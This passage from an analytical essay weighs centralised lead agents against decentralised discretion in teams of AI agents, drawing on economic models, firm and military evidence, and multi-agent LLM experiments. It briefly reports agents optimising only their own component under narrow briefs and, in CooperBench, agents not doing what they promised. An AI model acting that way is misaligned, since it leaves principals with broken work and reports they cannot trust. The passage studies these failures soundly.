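Alonso and colleagues find that centralisation does better only when both the bias and the need for coordination are large enough. Decentralisation does better at every positive value of *δ* if *λ* is between 1/2 and 17/28 (about 0.61). At the upper threshold, a manager gives his own division about one and a half times as much weight as the other. Decentralisation also does better at any level of bias if *δ* is below about 0.19. The following losses come from the paper's formulas, with *δ* = 1 and a variance of 1 in each division.

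| Bias *λ* | Headquarters decides | Divisions decide |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 0.6 | 0.843 | 0.839 |
| 0.75 | 0.883 | 0.896 |
| 1 | 0.920 | 1.000 |

The differences are small, and they shrink further when coordination matters a great deal. At *δ* = 10 and *λ* = 0.6, the loss is 1.0269 if the divisions decide and 1.0271 if headquarters does. Decentralisation can therefore do better however important coordination is, which counters the claim that strong interdependence requires a centre. But when coordination matters this much, the advantage is too small to be a good reason to reorganise a team that already has a centre.

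Communication makes a bigger difference. At *δ* = 1, managers who care only about their own division but can send each other messages that nobody can check lose 1.00. The two agents writing the manual lost 1.33 without communication, even though they shared their aims completely.

The result also depends on timing. If one manager decides first and the other can see that decision, centralisation does better at any level of bias once *δ* is large enough, at least when the two divisions are equally uncertain. The first manager does what suits his own division because he knows the second will have to adjust. The second foresees this and exaggerates more to influence him. With the manual, going first helped because the agents shared a goal. The order of decisions matters for coding agents because the one that merges its work first has in effect decided first. But even when one manager decides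 first, decentralisation does better at any given *δ* if the bias is small enough.

Alonso and colleagues knew of no econometric test of these predictions, and their evidence from firms is informal.

### Agents under one owner

The managers are biased because of how firms pay and promote them. Alonso and colleagues note that a firm able to set *λ* freely would choose 1/2, and then it would make no difference who decided. Firms usually can't do this, because a manager works harder when his pay depends on his own division's results. An owner of AI agents has no obvious need to reward them this way and can give every agent the same overall goal. If the agents adopt that goal and tell each other everything relevant, the model gives no reason to prefer either structure.

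But an owner can create this kind of bias by accident. A billing agent whose whole brief is "Make the invoice tests pass" may treat its own component's success as the whole job, and so behave as if *λ* were close to 1. Training can have the same effect if it rewards an agent only for its own part of a task. We can't tell from the theory how often this happens. An easy precaution is to include the joint result in every brief, as the lead agent did when it asked for correct dates on both invoices and reports.

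The model also assumes that nobody can check a report, but coding agents can often back theirs with evidence, and the owner can usually read the files and messages they worked from. Being able to check reports strengthens the case for a center, because the paper's case for decentralisation depends on reports that can mislead. If everyone learned the truth, headquarters would do better whenever the agents had any bias, since bias would then distort only the agents' own decisions. At *δ* = 1 and *λ* = 1, the loss would be 0.80 if headquarters decided and 0.89 if the divisions did.

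An owner of AI agents can also make commitments that the firm in the model can't. The owner could use ordinary software to fix how a lead agent must respond to each kind of report, so that the agents reporting to it no longer gain by exaggerating. Alonso and colleagues point out that in theories where an organisation can make such commitments, centralisation never does worse than decentralisation.

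Those theories and the model both ignore the time and computation headquarters needs to read and think. A lead agent has to read every report, which uses tokens and delays whoever is waiting for an answer. To save time, it may ask for summaries, which can leave out the details that matter, as Hayek observed of statistics. For agents under one owner, omissions could easily matter more than exaggeration. In that case, the manual example is the better guide. At *δ* = 1, its center was worthwhile only if it missed less than 44 per cent of the variance.

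Talking among agents also gets harder as the team grows. A team of sixteen has 120 possible pairs, but a lead agent needs only sixteen reports. That favours a lead agent on a large job where almost everything depends on everything else. If each agent depends on only one or two others, it can talk to them directly without going through a lead agent.

Both models assume that everyone knows which decisions depend on one another, and this is the assumption most likely to fail. The library agent and the billing agent didn't know this. An agent that doesn't know about a dependency acts as if *δ* were 0, like the agents in the bottom row of the manual table. Neither honesty nor shared aims will help, because it doesn't know whom to tell. A lead agent that has looked across the whole job can tell the agents about the dependency without telling them how to do their work. In the date job, it could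 have written "The billing service prints whatever the library's date function returns, so agree on which of you will convert the date."

On this evidence, strong interdependence is a good reason to have someone look for connections between the parts and break ties. It is a weaker reason to write out each agent's steps, because a central coordinator often lacks the facts needed to choose them well.

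### Agents that serve different principals

Sometimes no one has authority over all the agents, because they work for different people. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, analyse cases in which each principal hands all decisions to its own agent and the agents then deal with one another. They distinguish control problems, in which an agent fails to act in line with its principal's preferences, from cooperation problems, in which the agents fail to work well together even if each does what its principal wants.

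Sourbut and colleagues divide both problems into alignment and capability, which gives four measures:

- **Individual alignment** is how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's.
- **Individual capability** is how close the agent comes to its best possible response to what the others do.
- **Collective alignment** is how closely the agents' preferences match their combined welfare.
- **Collective capability** is how far the agents improve on the worst result that self-interested play could produce.

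In their main example, two self-driving cars can each take a motorway or a beach road. By its own measure of success, each car scores 6 for the motorway and 2 for the beach road, but loses 3 if both take the motorway and 2 if both take the beach road. The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and score 3 each. If they had split up, one would have scored 6 and the other 2, for a total of 8 instead of 6.

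The passengers have different preferences from their cars. With both cars on the motorway, the passengers get payoffs of 2 and 3. If the first car took the beach road and the second the motorway, the passengers would get 4 and 6, because the first likes the view and the second would have a clear road. Better control would do much to solve the cooperation problem in this case. If the first car shared its passenger's preferences, it would never do worse by taking the beach road, and the second could then drive on an empty motorway.

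Better control doesn't always help, though. Suppose two companies each have an agent that collects information from the same public database. Each agent can send its queries one at a time or thousands at once. If both send them one at a time, both companies get nearly everything they need. If only one sends thousands at once, its company gets everything and the other's queries fail. If both do, the database almost stops. The first number in each cell is the benefit to Company A and the second is the benefit to Company B.

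| | B's agent is patient | B's agent floods |
|---|---|---|
| **A's agent is patient** | 95, 95 | 0, 100 |
| **A's agent floods** | 100, 0 | 5, 5 |

Company A does better if its agent floods the database, whatever Company B's agent does. It gets 100 instead of 95 if the other agent holds back, and 5 instead of 0 if the other agent floods. The same is true for Company B, so both agents flood the database and each company gets 5, when each would have got 95 if both had held back. Each agent has followed its brief correctly and served its company as well as it could, given what the other did.

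This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Sourbut and colleagues use the same kind of game to prove that almost all the available welfare can be lost even under perfect control. More detailed instructions wouldn't help either company, because a company that chose its agent's every step would also tell it to flood.

If one owner controlled both agents and wanted the highest total, the dilemma would disappear. Each agent would raise the total by being patient, from 100 to 190 if the other agent was patient and from 10 to 100 if it wasn't. The agents wouldn't have to care equally about both companies. In the terms of Alonso and colleagues' model, each would be patient as long as *λ* was below 0.95, so each would need to give the other company only slightly more than a twentieth of the weight. But the agents could still flood the database if the owner judged each only on the data it collected.

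Similar preferences aren't always enough for a good outcome. In the Traveller's Dilemma, another game that Sourbut and colleagues use, each agent names a number and both principals receive roughly the lower one, with a small bonus for the agent that named it and a small penalty for the other. If one agent names 100, the other does slightly better by naming 99, the first then prefers 98, and so on down to the lowest number allowed. As the range of numbers grows, the principals' preferences become almost identical, since both want high numbers, but perfectly self-interested agents still lose nearly everything. Agents that could make a binding agreement to name 100 would avoid this, which is why Sourbut and colleagues measure collective capability separately.

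They also simulated randomly generated games with about ten possible outcomes. The principals' welfare rose with each of the four measures when they held the other three at 0.9. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attribute to how easy it is to coordinate in such small games. Because the payoffs were random, the results are little evidence of how much each measure matters for real AI systems.

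Sourbut and colleagues also found that, given a record of choices and payoffs, they could estimate alignment much more accurately than capability. Judging both how capable each agent is alone and how well the agents cooperate requires observing them alone and in a group. A company that tests a model on a hundred old jobs, one agent at a time, may therefore learn a good deal about control but almost nothing about how well its agents would cooperate on the database.

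The two companies could agree to be patient, but each would be tempted to break the agreement unless it could detect flooding and respond. The database's operator could instead limit how many queries anyone may send at once. Both agents would then be free to choose what to look up and in what order, and neither could gain by flooding.

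## Does the record of armies and firms carry over to AI agents?

Defenders of delegated discretion appeal to experience as well as theory. Firms and armies have long let people on the spot make decisions. If this usually worked, that is some reason to expect it to work with AI agents, but only if what made it work with people still holds when the subordinate is a program.

### Plant managers in a recession

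People have long disagreed about whether a firm should centralise in a crisis. During the depression of 1920–21, one senior manager at the chemical company DuPont wanted a "dictator" with full authority to deal with the emergency, while another wanted to give authority to the heads of the product divisions. DuPont's managers argued for months before the company gave authority to the division heads. In June 2009, the Economist Intelligence Unit advised firms to decentralise during the recession, and in December it advised them to centralise.

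Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2021), in *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times*, tested both views on data from that recession. They begin with a model in the tradition of Aghion and Tirole. A plant manager picks a project. With probability *α* the manager's favourite is also the most profitable project, and otherwise it costs the firm *k*. If headquarters has kept authority, it can watch early results and reverse a bad choice. Let *P* be the probability that the results reveal what the manager chose, and *C* the cost of watching. The gain from centralising is then

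*P*(1 − *α*)*k* − *C*

Suppose *α* is 0.5, *k* is 40, *P* is 0.5 and *C* is 6. The firm gains 4 by centralising. In a recession, *k* might rise to 60 because managers resist closures and layoffs that the firm now needs, and the gain would rise to 9. But a recession also makes results harder to interpret. If *P* falls to 0.1 while *k* is 60, the firm loses 3 by centralising. The theory doesn't determine which effect is larger, so the researchers turned to two surveys of manufacturers.

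| | World Management Survey | US Census Bureau survey |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 1,330 medium-sized firms with sales data, in ten OECD countries | About 8,800 plants in the United States |
| Date of the autonomy measure | 2006 | 2005, as managers recalled it in 2010 |
| Decisions covered | Investment, hiring, new products, sales and marketing | The same four, plus pay rises and prices |
| How hard the recession hit | Change in exports of the firm's industry in its country | Change in US exports of the plant's own products |

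In the international survey, interviewers telephoned plant managers and asked how much they could invest without approval from headquarters, and who made the other decisions in practice. The managers didn't know that the interviewers were scoring their answers, and the interviewers didn't know how well the firms were doing. Aghion and colleagues put the answers on a common scale and averaged them.

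In industries whose exports fell, sales dropped by 8.2 per cent a year at the more decentralised firms and by 11.8 per cent at the more centralised ones. Where exports held up, there was almost no difference. The American plants showed a very similar pattern, with the more decentralised ones ahead by 3.5 percentage points. The gap opened in 2008 and closed after about five years. Before the recession, both kinds of firm had grown at similar rates, even in the industries it later hit hardest. Decentralised firms in hard-hit industries also did better on productivity, which counts against the idea that only headquarters can push through efficiencies.

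The researchers think local information explains much of the result. They measured turbulence by how many products plants added or dropped, and found that autonomy helped more where this number rose more. When they controlled for turbulence, the apparent effect of falling exports shrank by a quarter and was no longer statistically significant. The benefit also came mainly from autonomy over products and sales, where a plant manager might be the first to notice a change in demand, and much less from autonomy over hiring and investment.

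They tested several other explanations:

- **Fear of bankruptcy.** Managers might behave better when their firm could fail. Allowing for debts and for ties to Lehman Brothers and other weak banks barely changed the result.
- **Better firms.** Decentralised firms might simply have better managers, more educated staff or newer technology. The result survived controls for all of these.
- **Less need to coordinate.** A recession might make it matter less whether plants act together. The result held after controls for size, the spread of plants across states or countries, and outsourcing.
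- **Something else about the firm.** Among plants of the same firm, those with more autonomy still did better in the recession.
- **An older trend.** The same comparison on earlier years showed no such advantage.

This is careful work, but nobody assigned autonomy to firms at random. The researchers looked for an outside cause of decentralisation that could stand in for an experiment. The best candidate was trust among people in a firm's region, but they rejected it because trust could help a firm through a recession in other ways. They also warn that decentralisation will be the wrong choice in many environments. By their estimates, autonomy went with faster growth only where an industry's exports were growing by less than 8 per cent. Two-thirds of the firms in the international survey were in that position after the recession began, compared with 12 per cent before.

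In a 2017 version of the paper, Aghion and colleagues made the bolder claim that differences in firms' organisation accounted for about 15 per cent of the differences between countries in growth after the crisis. This claim deserves less weight. The published abstract omits the figure, which averages very different cases. In the calculation, organisation accounts for almost all of the gap between France and the United States but virtually none of Britain's performance, and leaving out Sweden doubles the overall figure.

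The study also covers only part of discretion, because it recorded who could decide but little about how detailed anyone's instructions were. It measured discretion over investment by the largest sum a manager could spend without approval, which is a cap of the kind Holmström recommended. So the result supports wide bounds at least as much as free choice. Also, two plants that make different goods usually depend on each other less than two agents that edit one program.

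### Whether armies that delegate fight better

Military evidence is older and much less rigorous. Charles Miller's *Mission Command in a Multi-Domain Littoral Environment*, an article in the Australian Army Journal, reviews the research on mission command. Until recently, most scholars agreed that mission command makes armies more effective.

Stephen Biddle gave the fullest account of why armies came to delegate decisions. In the early nineteenth century, soldiers fought in dense formations and a general could see most of the battlefield. Then rifles, breech-loading weapons and automatic fire forced troops to spread out to survive. By the end of the First World War, even a junior officer could hardly see most of his own men, and few of them could hear him. Orders from above came too late or didn't fit the situation, so the men on the spot had to decide. Supporters of this view cite the German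 army in both world wars, Israel's army in 1967 and the US Marines in the Gulf War of 1991. More recently, many observers have credited mission command for Ukraine's resistance to the Russian invasion.

The evidence for the consensus is weaker than the number of studies suggests. Several researchers try to explain why some armies centralise, and assume that centralising weakens them. For example, Caitlin Talmadge argues that autocrats who fear a coup keep command centralised and that their armies fight worse as a result. Such rulers may well weaken their armies in other ways too, so a poor record in battle doesn't show how much centralised command contributed.

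The German case, the original and most influential one, is also in dispute. David Stahel argues that German tactical command in the Second World War was usually centralised. He thinks senior officers who seemed to be practising mission command were often acting as they chose instead of serving their commander's intent. If he is right, the German army is poor evidence for mission command.

Other scholars have tried to identify when each style works. Ryan Grauer finds centralised command more appropriate when the tactical situation changes slowly. Political Violence at a Glance's *How Organization Theorists Help Explain Military Power* links an army's command structure to how well it manages information, in wars from the Mongol conquests to Iraq in 2003. Michael Hunzeker argues that an army adapts best when it lets units experiment and then uses central authority to spread what works. He notes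 that armies in the First World War sometimes switched between central and local control of artillery fire on the same day.

Miller broadly sides with the sceptics. Satellites and helmet cameras now show commanders much of what their subordinates see, and modern attacks involve more units that must act together. In Ukraine, attackers survey a sector with drones, isolate it, wear down its defenders and pin them in place, and only then send in tanks and infantry. A commander who attacked early on his own initiative would probably lose his force. Miller still expects local decisions to work best in some settings, such as jungle fighting, and wants the Australian Army to train in both styles.

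None of these wars allows as clean a comparison as plants of the same firm do. Still, in both the military and the business research, local decisions help most when circumstances change faster than the centre can follow.

### People who keep control when they shouldn't

*The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) gives a reason to doubt that firms have adopted delegation wherever it would benefit them. The researchers turned Aghion and Tirole's theory into a laboratory game with 504 participants, mostly students in Zurich.

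In each of ten rounds, a principal and an agent had to choose one of 36 cards. One lay face up and was worth 10 points to each player. Among the 35 face-down cards, one was best for the principal, another was best for the agent, and 33 were worth nothing. The principal decided whether to keep the right to choose or give it to the agent. Each player then picked an effort level from 0 to 100, which was the percentage chance of seeing what all the cards were worth. Low effort took few points from the player, and maximum effort took 25. Finally, the player without the right to choose recommended a card, and the other player chose one.

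Each player's favourite card was worth 40 points to that player, and the researchers varied its value to the other player. Theory predicted that a principal should always delegate when the agent's favourite was worth 35 points to the principal, and never when it was worth 20.

| Agent's favourite is worth to principal | Principal's favourite is worth to agent | Predicted delegation | Actual delegation | Principal's average earnings: kept authority | Principal's average earnings: delegated |
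|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | 0% | 16.3% | 18.3 | 17.6 |
| 20 | 20 | 0% | 13.9% | 19.0 | 15.0 |
| 35 | 35 | 100% | 35.5% | 19.1 | 24.9 |
| 35 | 20 | 100% | 42.7% | 18.4 | 26.6 |

Principals in the bottom two rows gave up a good deal of money by keeping control. The researchers asked them how much effort they expected from their agents, and on those expectations delegating would have earned them more in 68 and 92 per cent of the cases in which they kept authority, so pessimism doesn't fully explain their choice. Practice helped somewhat, but in a longer version with a larger reward for delegating, principals still delegated only 56.5 per cent of the time in the last 25 of 50 rounds.

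Part of the reason seems to be that principals dislike being overruled. Some principals delegated, learned what the cards were worth, and then saw the agent choose a card other than the one they preferred. They were less likely to delegate in the next round than principals who had delegated without learning the cards' values, even though the agent's card paid both groups the same.

Authority also changed how hard people worked, and by more than the theory predicts. Players with authority put in too much effort. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those without it put in none, even though a small effort cost almost nothing.

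A card game among strangers leaves out reputation and long acquaintance, which might make delegation easier at work. But if real managers behave even somewhat like the principals in the game, the fact that many organisations are centralised is weak evidence that they should be.

### Knowledge and speed

None of this research involved AI agents, so we can only infer whether it applies to them, and the answer depends on the mechanism behind each finding. One reason to think it applies is that Hayek's argument requires only that the party doing the work knows things the principal doesn't, and does not rely on wages or pride. One reason for doubt is that the plant managers in the recession were people whom firms had selected and could dismiss, and their success may have depended on that.

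The argument about local information seems to carry over best. The lead agent in Anthropic's research system was much like a distant headquarters because it couldn't redirect its subagents while they worked. Research, where each finding changes the next search, resembles the turbulent industries where autonomy helped. Converting the date format in 40 similar services is more like working in an industry with steady demand, where autonomy made no visible difference.

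The main difference is that a principal can record everything an AI agent does. Headquarters had to guess from sales figures what a plant manager had chosen, but a log shows what an agent did. In the recession model, *P* would then stay near 1 however confusing the results were. With *α* at 0.5 and *k* at 60, centralising would be worth 30 − *C*, so it would be worthwhile unless reading the log was very expensive. This would remove much of the model's case for delegating in turbulent times.

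However, the model assumes that headquarters can recognise a bad choice once it sees it. A log would show that the library agent changed one function, but not that the invoice numbers depended on the old output. Miller similarly argues that better sensors narrow the information gap between an army commander and a subordinate, but one person can take in only a limited amount. A lead agent that reads every log in full also repeats much of the work it delegated.

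The Mitchell Institute's *Distributed Judgment* (2026), a paper on air power, proposes to "separate information from permission" by spreading information widely while leaving tactical decisions to those close to the action. Software agents could do this easily by reading one another's records. The billing agent would have seen the library agent's change before writing its own, without needing anyone's approval. The information would have to be selective, though, since Anthropic's early agents distracted one another with constant updates.

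Speed is a more complicated argument than military doctrine suggests. Miller cites research by Aswamenakul, Smaldino and Marghetis, who conclude that organisations in a hurry should centralise more, because consulting many people takes time. The two claims are compatible, because the fastest approach depends on how many agents must be involved in the decision. When one agent can decide alone, as with the repair to the invoice numbers, it is usually fastest to let it do so. When several agents would have to agree first, as they did about where to convert the date, a lead agent can settle the matter faster.

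Waiting for a human is probably worse for an AI agent than for a plant manager. A two-day wait for approval matters little to a manager who has spent three months preparing a product. But an agent that waits an hour for an answer during a ten-minute job is idle most of the time, and the agents that depend on it may be idle too.

### Effort, careers and blame

In Aghion and Tirole's theory, delegation helps partly because it makes subordinates try harder, and the players who chose zero effort suggest that this matters a great deal among people. There is little reason to count on it with AI agents. Anthropic's early agents tended to do too much work, and the engineers corrected this by changing the prompt, without changing who had authority. This is one company's account of mid-2025 models, but it suggests that a principal can adjust an agent's effort without delegating any decisions.

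The evidence from the recession doesn't depend much on this mechanism. If motivation had produced the result, plants with more autonomy should arguably have done better in ordinary years too, and they didn't. This inference isn't certain, because firms may already have chosen the degree of autonomy that suited them in ordinary years.

Career concerns can strengthen or weaken the case for delegating to people. A plant manager may resist a closure that the firm needs, and this kind of conflict is the main reason to centralise in a crisis. It should be rarer with AI agents, which have no job or department to protect, though their training can still bias them.

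But a career also restrains people. A plant manager who can spend a large sum knows that a reckless purchase could lead to dismissal. Human organisations rarely write this limit down because it comes with employment. It is part of why the worker in Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's example walks round the vase. No way of dismissing a language model is known to have the same effect. A brief that gives an AI agent as much formal freedom as a plant manager may therefore give it more freedom in practice, and the principal would need to set explicit limits to reproduce the human arrangement.

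People still answer for an AI agent's mistakes, which gives the engineer responsible an incentive to approve every step, whether or not the approvals improve the work. The US Air Force likewise has strong incentives to centralise decisions to manage risk, according to the Mitchell Institute. The reluctance to delegate that Fehr and colleagues found may carry over too, since a human principal can resent being overruled by software. Their experiment tested only people, so it is unclear whether an AI lead agent would hold on to decisions in the same way.

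### Shared training and trust

Trust appears to make delegation possible in firms as well as armies. Bloom et al. (2012) found that firms in high-trust regions delegate much more, even after controlling for country and many other factors. A manager who trusts a subordinate can delegate decisions without checking each one.

Copies of one model have had exactly the same training, which no officer corps can match. This may help each copy predict how the others will read an instruction, but it also means that they can share the same errors. Carlini's agents were all copies of Claude, and they still overwrote one another's fixes.

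People also come to trust a colleague over years of working together, but a company can replace the model behind its agents in an afternoon. The old version's good record may be a poor guide to the new one. A prudent company would treat a new model like a newly arrived officer and widen its discretion as evidence comes in.

### Reorganising a team

The recession study depended on firms being slow to reorganise. If every firm could have adopted the best structure at once, the researchers would have had no centralised firms to compare. Hard-hit firms tended to decentralise, but gradually. The correlation between a firm's autonomy score in one year and the next was 0.71 in the international data and 0.97 in the American data, and the true figure probably lies between them.

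A principal can change the structure of an AI team far faster than that of an army or a firm. Cursor moved its coding agents from equal status to separate planners and workers as an engineering change, without the months of internal argument that DuPont went through. The principal therefore has less need to find one structure that works on average. A lead agent could set the interface between two components, let each agent choose its own method within its component, and take back control when the components have to be combined. This resembles Miller's advice to train for both command styles, and Hunzeker's gunners did something similar with much slower communications.

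However, switching causes problems when it leaves a new agent with half-finished work. The lead agent also has to notice that the situation has changed. If it never learns about the invoice numbers, it has no reason to loosen the billing agent's instructions, even if it could do so quickly.

### Reading long instructions

Soldiers and managers have limited time to read orders, and under fire they may remember only a few lines. This is one practical reason to keep a statement of intent short, but it applies much less to language models. Sixteen people reading a 3,000-word brief at 250 words a minute would spend more than three hours on it between them. Sixteen agents would process it in seconds, using perhaps 64,000 tokens in total.

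AI agents can read long instructions easily, so a principal can give them far more steps and exceptions than any employee would put up with. This supports the case for detailed instructions, but it also supports the case for discretion, since the extra words can just as well explain the purpose of the work and what other agents are doing. The fuller briefs in Lan and colleagues' search system added this kind of context rather than a fixed procedure.

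Agents also don't always follow the instructions they read, as some of the failures that Cemri and colleagues catalogued show. And even if agents can read long briefs easily, a longer brief still leaves out whatever its writer doesn't know. The lead agent in the date job could have sent a hundred pages without mentioning the line that builds the invoice numbers, because it had never read that line.

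## What experiments on AI teams show

The record of armies and firms is indirect evidence about AI agents. Researchers can test agents more directly by giving a team of language-model agents the same job many times and changing how much the agents may decide. But the experiments vary different things, such as how much of a procedure the agents see, who chooses their roles, or how large a task each agent receives, and a result about one may not hold for the others.

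### Showing agents part of a procedure

In *Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination*, Rachmut, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave teams of 16 agents problems that no agent could solve alone. Each agent could exchange messages only with its neighbours in a network. In graph colouring, every agent picks a colour, and linked agents must pick different ones, just as nearby radio stations must use different frequencies. If no agent has more than four neighbours, five colours are enough, because each agent can find one that none of its neighbours is using. But two neighbours choosing at the same moment can still pick the same colour, a coordination failure much like the double conversion of the dates.

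The researchers varied how much of a known algorithm the agents saw. Some teams received only the task, while others received the full procedure in pseudocode, a program outline written for people to read. In between, some agents received helper functions, such as a rule for proposing a colour, but no instructions on when to use them. Others received the main sequence of steps without the helper functions. The idea came from adjustable autonomy, though here the level of autonomy stayed fixed during each run.

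The agents also solved two other problems. In matching, they pair up with neighbours until no more pairs can form. In vertex cover, the team selects as few agents as it can while keeping a selected agent on at least one end of every link. The table gives the errors for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the three models tested, on a logarithmic scale where lower is better. In colouring, a network with one clashing pair scores 0.69, one with two scores 1.61, and one with three scores 2.30.

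| What the agents received | Colouring | Matching | Smallest vertex cover, simple algorithm | Smallest vertex cover, search algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 1.99 | 1.03 | 2.90 | 2.90 |
| Helper functions in words | 0.55 | 0.78 | 2.35 | 4.23 |
| Helper functions in pseudocode | 0.34 | 0.80 | 3.29 | 2.77 |
| Main sequence only | 1.05 | 1.85 | 2.83 | 3.97 |
| Full procedure | 0.76 | 2.61 | 3.68 | 1.54 |

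Every kind of guidance helped with colouring. The best score, 0.34, is about what a team would get if half its networks had one clash and the rest had none. But each average covers only 15 networks, and the gap between 0.34 and 0.76 is about one and a half times its standard error. The colouring results are therefore good evidence that guidance helps, but weak evidence that partial guidance works better than a full procedure. The matching results are better evidence for the second claim, because agents with the full procedure did much worse than agents with no guidance.

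Correct instructions made the agents perform worse, and Rachmut and colleagues suggest that too much detail constrains a model's reasoning. Ordinary code running the same algorithm solved colouring, matching and a simpler version of vertex cover perfectly, so the agents must have failed to carry it out properly. A model that follows long instructions more reliably might do better. The result also raises a problem for defenders of detailed instructions, because a principal who can write a procedure exact enough for software to run may not need an agent for that part of the job.

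The researchers conclude that intermediate guidance works best, but the result depends on which part of the method they fixed. In matching, fixing the helper functions worked slightly better than giving no guidance, while fixing only the main sequence nearly doubled the error score. The results differed even though both approaches leave the agents an intermediate amount of freedom.

The search algorithm, in the last column, is the clearest exception. It makes agents choose in a strict order and undo earlier choices when they reach a conflict. With this algorithm, the full procedure gave the lowest error and helper functions described in words gave the highest, the reverse of the result with the simple algorithm. In a harder version of colouring with only three colours, no part of the search algorithm clearly helped. Search finds the best answer given enough time, but the researchers limited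 the rounds of messages. Under that limit even ordinary code made errors, and some of the Gemini teams outperformed it.

The other two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, are small. Llama improved with almost any guidance, and Qwen hardly responded to it. None of the three models is close to the strongest available in late 2026.

### Free roles and finished work

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) varied who chose the agents' roles. The tasks were invented office problems, such as planning a company's move to a stricter security system. Another language model scored each answer between 0.25 and 1. A pilot used 8 agents running GPT-4.1-mini, and a later test used 16 running Claude Sonnet 4.6.

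| Arrangement | Who chooses the roles | What an agent sees first | Pilot | Later test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent, for everyone | Its assigned role | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Fixed order | Each agent | The finished work of earlier agents | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Announced intentions | Each agent | What the others intend to do | 0.510 | – |
| Full autonomy | Each agent | Roles from previous tasks | 0.503 | – |

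Dochkina concludes that a little structure with free choice of roles works better than full control or full autonomy. But agents in the fixed order could read what earlier agents had finished as well as choose their roles. In the other two arrangements with free roles, agents had no finished work to read, and they scored lower than the coordinator's team. This suggests that much of the gain came from reading finished work, which Dochkina also thinks was important.

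None of the four arrangements has a coordinator that assigns roles one at a time after reading the work so far. A fairer test would include one. In the earlier manual example, the expected loss fell when the second agent could read the first agent's finished half. Reading finished work can therefore improve coordination without changing who has authority. However, it is slower, since 16 agents have to work one after another instead of in parallel.

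The scoring is another weakness. Dochkina acknowledges that a language-model judge may score long answers higher, and answers could easily be longer when agents add to them in turn. The fixed order also did about 12 per cent better than the coordinator with two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. The result is therefore less likely to be peculiar to one model, but the same judge scored those answers too.

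### Smaller tasks or freer agents

Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, tried to put delegation on a single scale from 0 to 1. At 0, a central controller plans the whole job, picks an agent for each step and reviews the results. At 1, the job goes to a network of agents, where the agent holding it can do it, split it or pass it on. In between, a coordinator splits the job into pieces, then sends each piece at random to the controller or the network.

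The scale varies both the size of the pieces and the chance that a piece goes to the network. From 0 to 0.5, the pieces are small and the chance rises from 0 to 1. Just above 0.5, the pieces become larger and the chance drops almost to 0, then rises again. Peng and colleagues tested 15 settings with five agents, all running Qwen3-Next-80B. MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, appears twice below because the agents brought experience from a different set of training questions each time.

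| Questions | Controller only (0) | Split, then almost all to controller (0.0001) | Best intermediate setting | Network only (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 21.7% | 75.0% | 88.7% | 95.3% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 61.9% | 60.0% | 66.7% | 48.1% |
| MMLU-Pro, experience from BBH | 66.2% | 82.4% | 85.6% | 84.1% |
| MMLU-Pro, experience from MMLU-Pro | 70.5% | 83.9% | 84.8% | 64.3% |
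| R-Bench-T (graduate-level problems) | 55.8% | 63.3% | 73.0% | 55.4% |
| SMFR (two-investor problems) | 24.3% | 41.1% | 41.1% | 4.2% |

An intermediate setting had the highest average in five of the six cases. That count alone is weak evidence for discretion within bounds, because 13 of the 15 settings were intermediate, and one of them would come first about 87 per cent of the time even if the setting made no difference. Some of the leads are also small. In the first MMLU-Pro case, the best intermediate setting beat the network by 1.5 percentage points, or two or three questions out of 168. The lead of 17 points on R-Bench-T is much harder to attribute to chance.

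The larger leads seem to come mostly from splitting the job. At a setting of 0.0001, only about one piece in 5,000 goes to the network, so the agents have hardly more freedom than at 0, yet accuracy on BBH rises from 21.7 to 75.0 per cent. The main difference is that a coordinator now divides the question and combines the answers. Peng and colleagues also do not attribute the gains to mixing the controller and the network. One of the best intermediate settings sent every piece to the network, and another sent almost every piece to the controller.

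Comparing 0.0001 with 0.5 tests freedom more cleanly, because the pieces are small at both settings and only their destination changes. Moving the pieces from the controller to the network, which gives more freedom, raised accuracy by 13 points on BBH, 6.5 on R-Bench-T and 3 in the first MMLU-Pro case. It made no difference in the second MMLU-Pro case, and lowered accuracy by 2 points on AIME and nearly 7 on SMFR.

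Peng and colleagues also ran each setting two or three times. Results varied more between runs when agents received larger pieces, with 1.1 to 4.0 times the variance. They suggest that a larger piece leaves more choices to the agent that receives it, so small early differences can grow. Two or three runs give only a rough estimate of variance, but *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), a study of coding teams, found a similar pattern. Two sessions gave very similar results when the task fixed how agents worked together, as in a chain, but could differ greatly when the task left this open. On one job, teams of eight agents touched an average of 18.0 files per run in one session and 4.3 in the other.

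Free teams' results vary widely, so a principal learns little from seeing one succeed once. This variation matters more when one bad result does a lot of harm, and a principal might then accept a slightly lower average to reduce it.

### Coding agents that can't see each other's work

One message between the library agent and the billing agent would have saved the invoices if one had sent it and the other had acted on it. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether coding agents can coordinate in this way. In each of its 652 tasks, two agents add different features to the same program. Each agent works on its own copy and sees only its own assignment, but the two can message each other at any time. The researchers then merge both sets of changes and run the tests for both features.

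The two features are always compatible, though the researchers' own separate solutions conflict in 77.3 per cent of the tasks. For comparison, a single agent builds both features. The experiment therefore varies how many agents share the work but leaves the choice of method open in both cases.

Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25 per cent of the tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent working alone. Khatua and colleagues found that working in pairs lowered success by an average of 30 per cent across models. In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 30.0 per cent with four.

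Being able to send messages reduced merge conflicts but did not significantly improve success. Pairs that began with a plan had conflicts 29.4 per cent of the time, compared with 51.5 per cent for the others. Agents could agree on who would edit which lines and still build features that didn't work together. In one case, they settled the line numbers but never discussed what values their code should use.

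The researchers read through 50 failed attempts to find the main cause of each:

- In 42 per cent, an agent had heard its partner's plan but worked as if the partner weren't carrying it out.
- In 32 per cent, an agent didn't do what it had promised.
- In 26 per cent, the agents failed to share information or answer questions.

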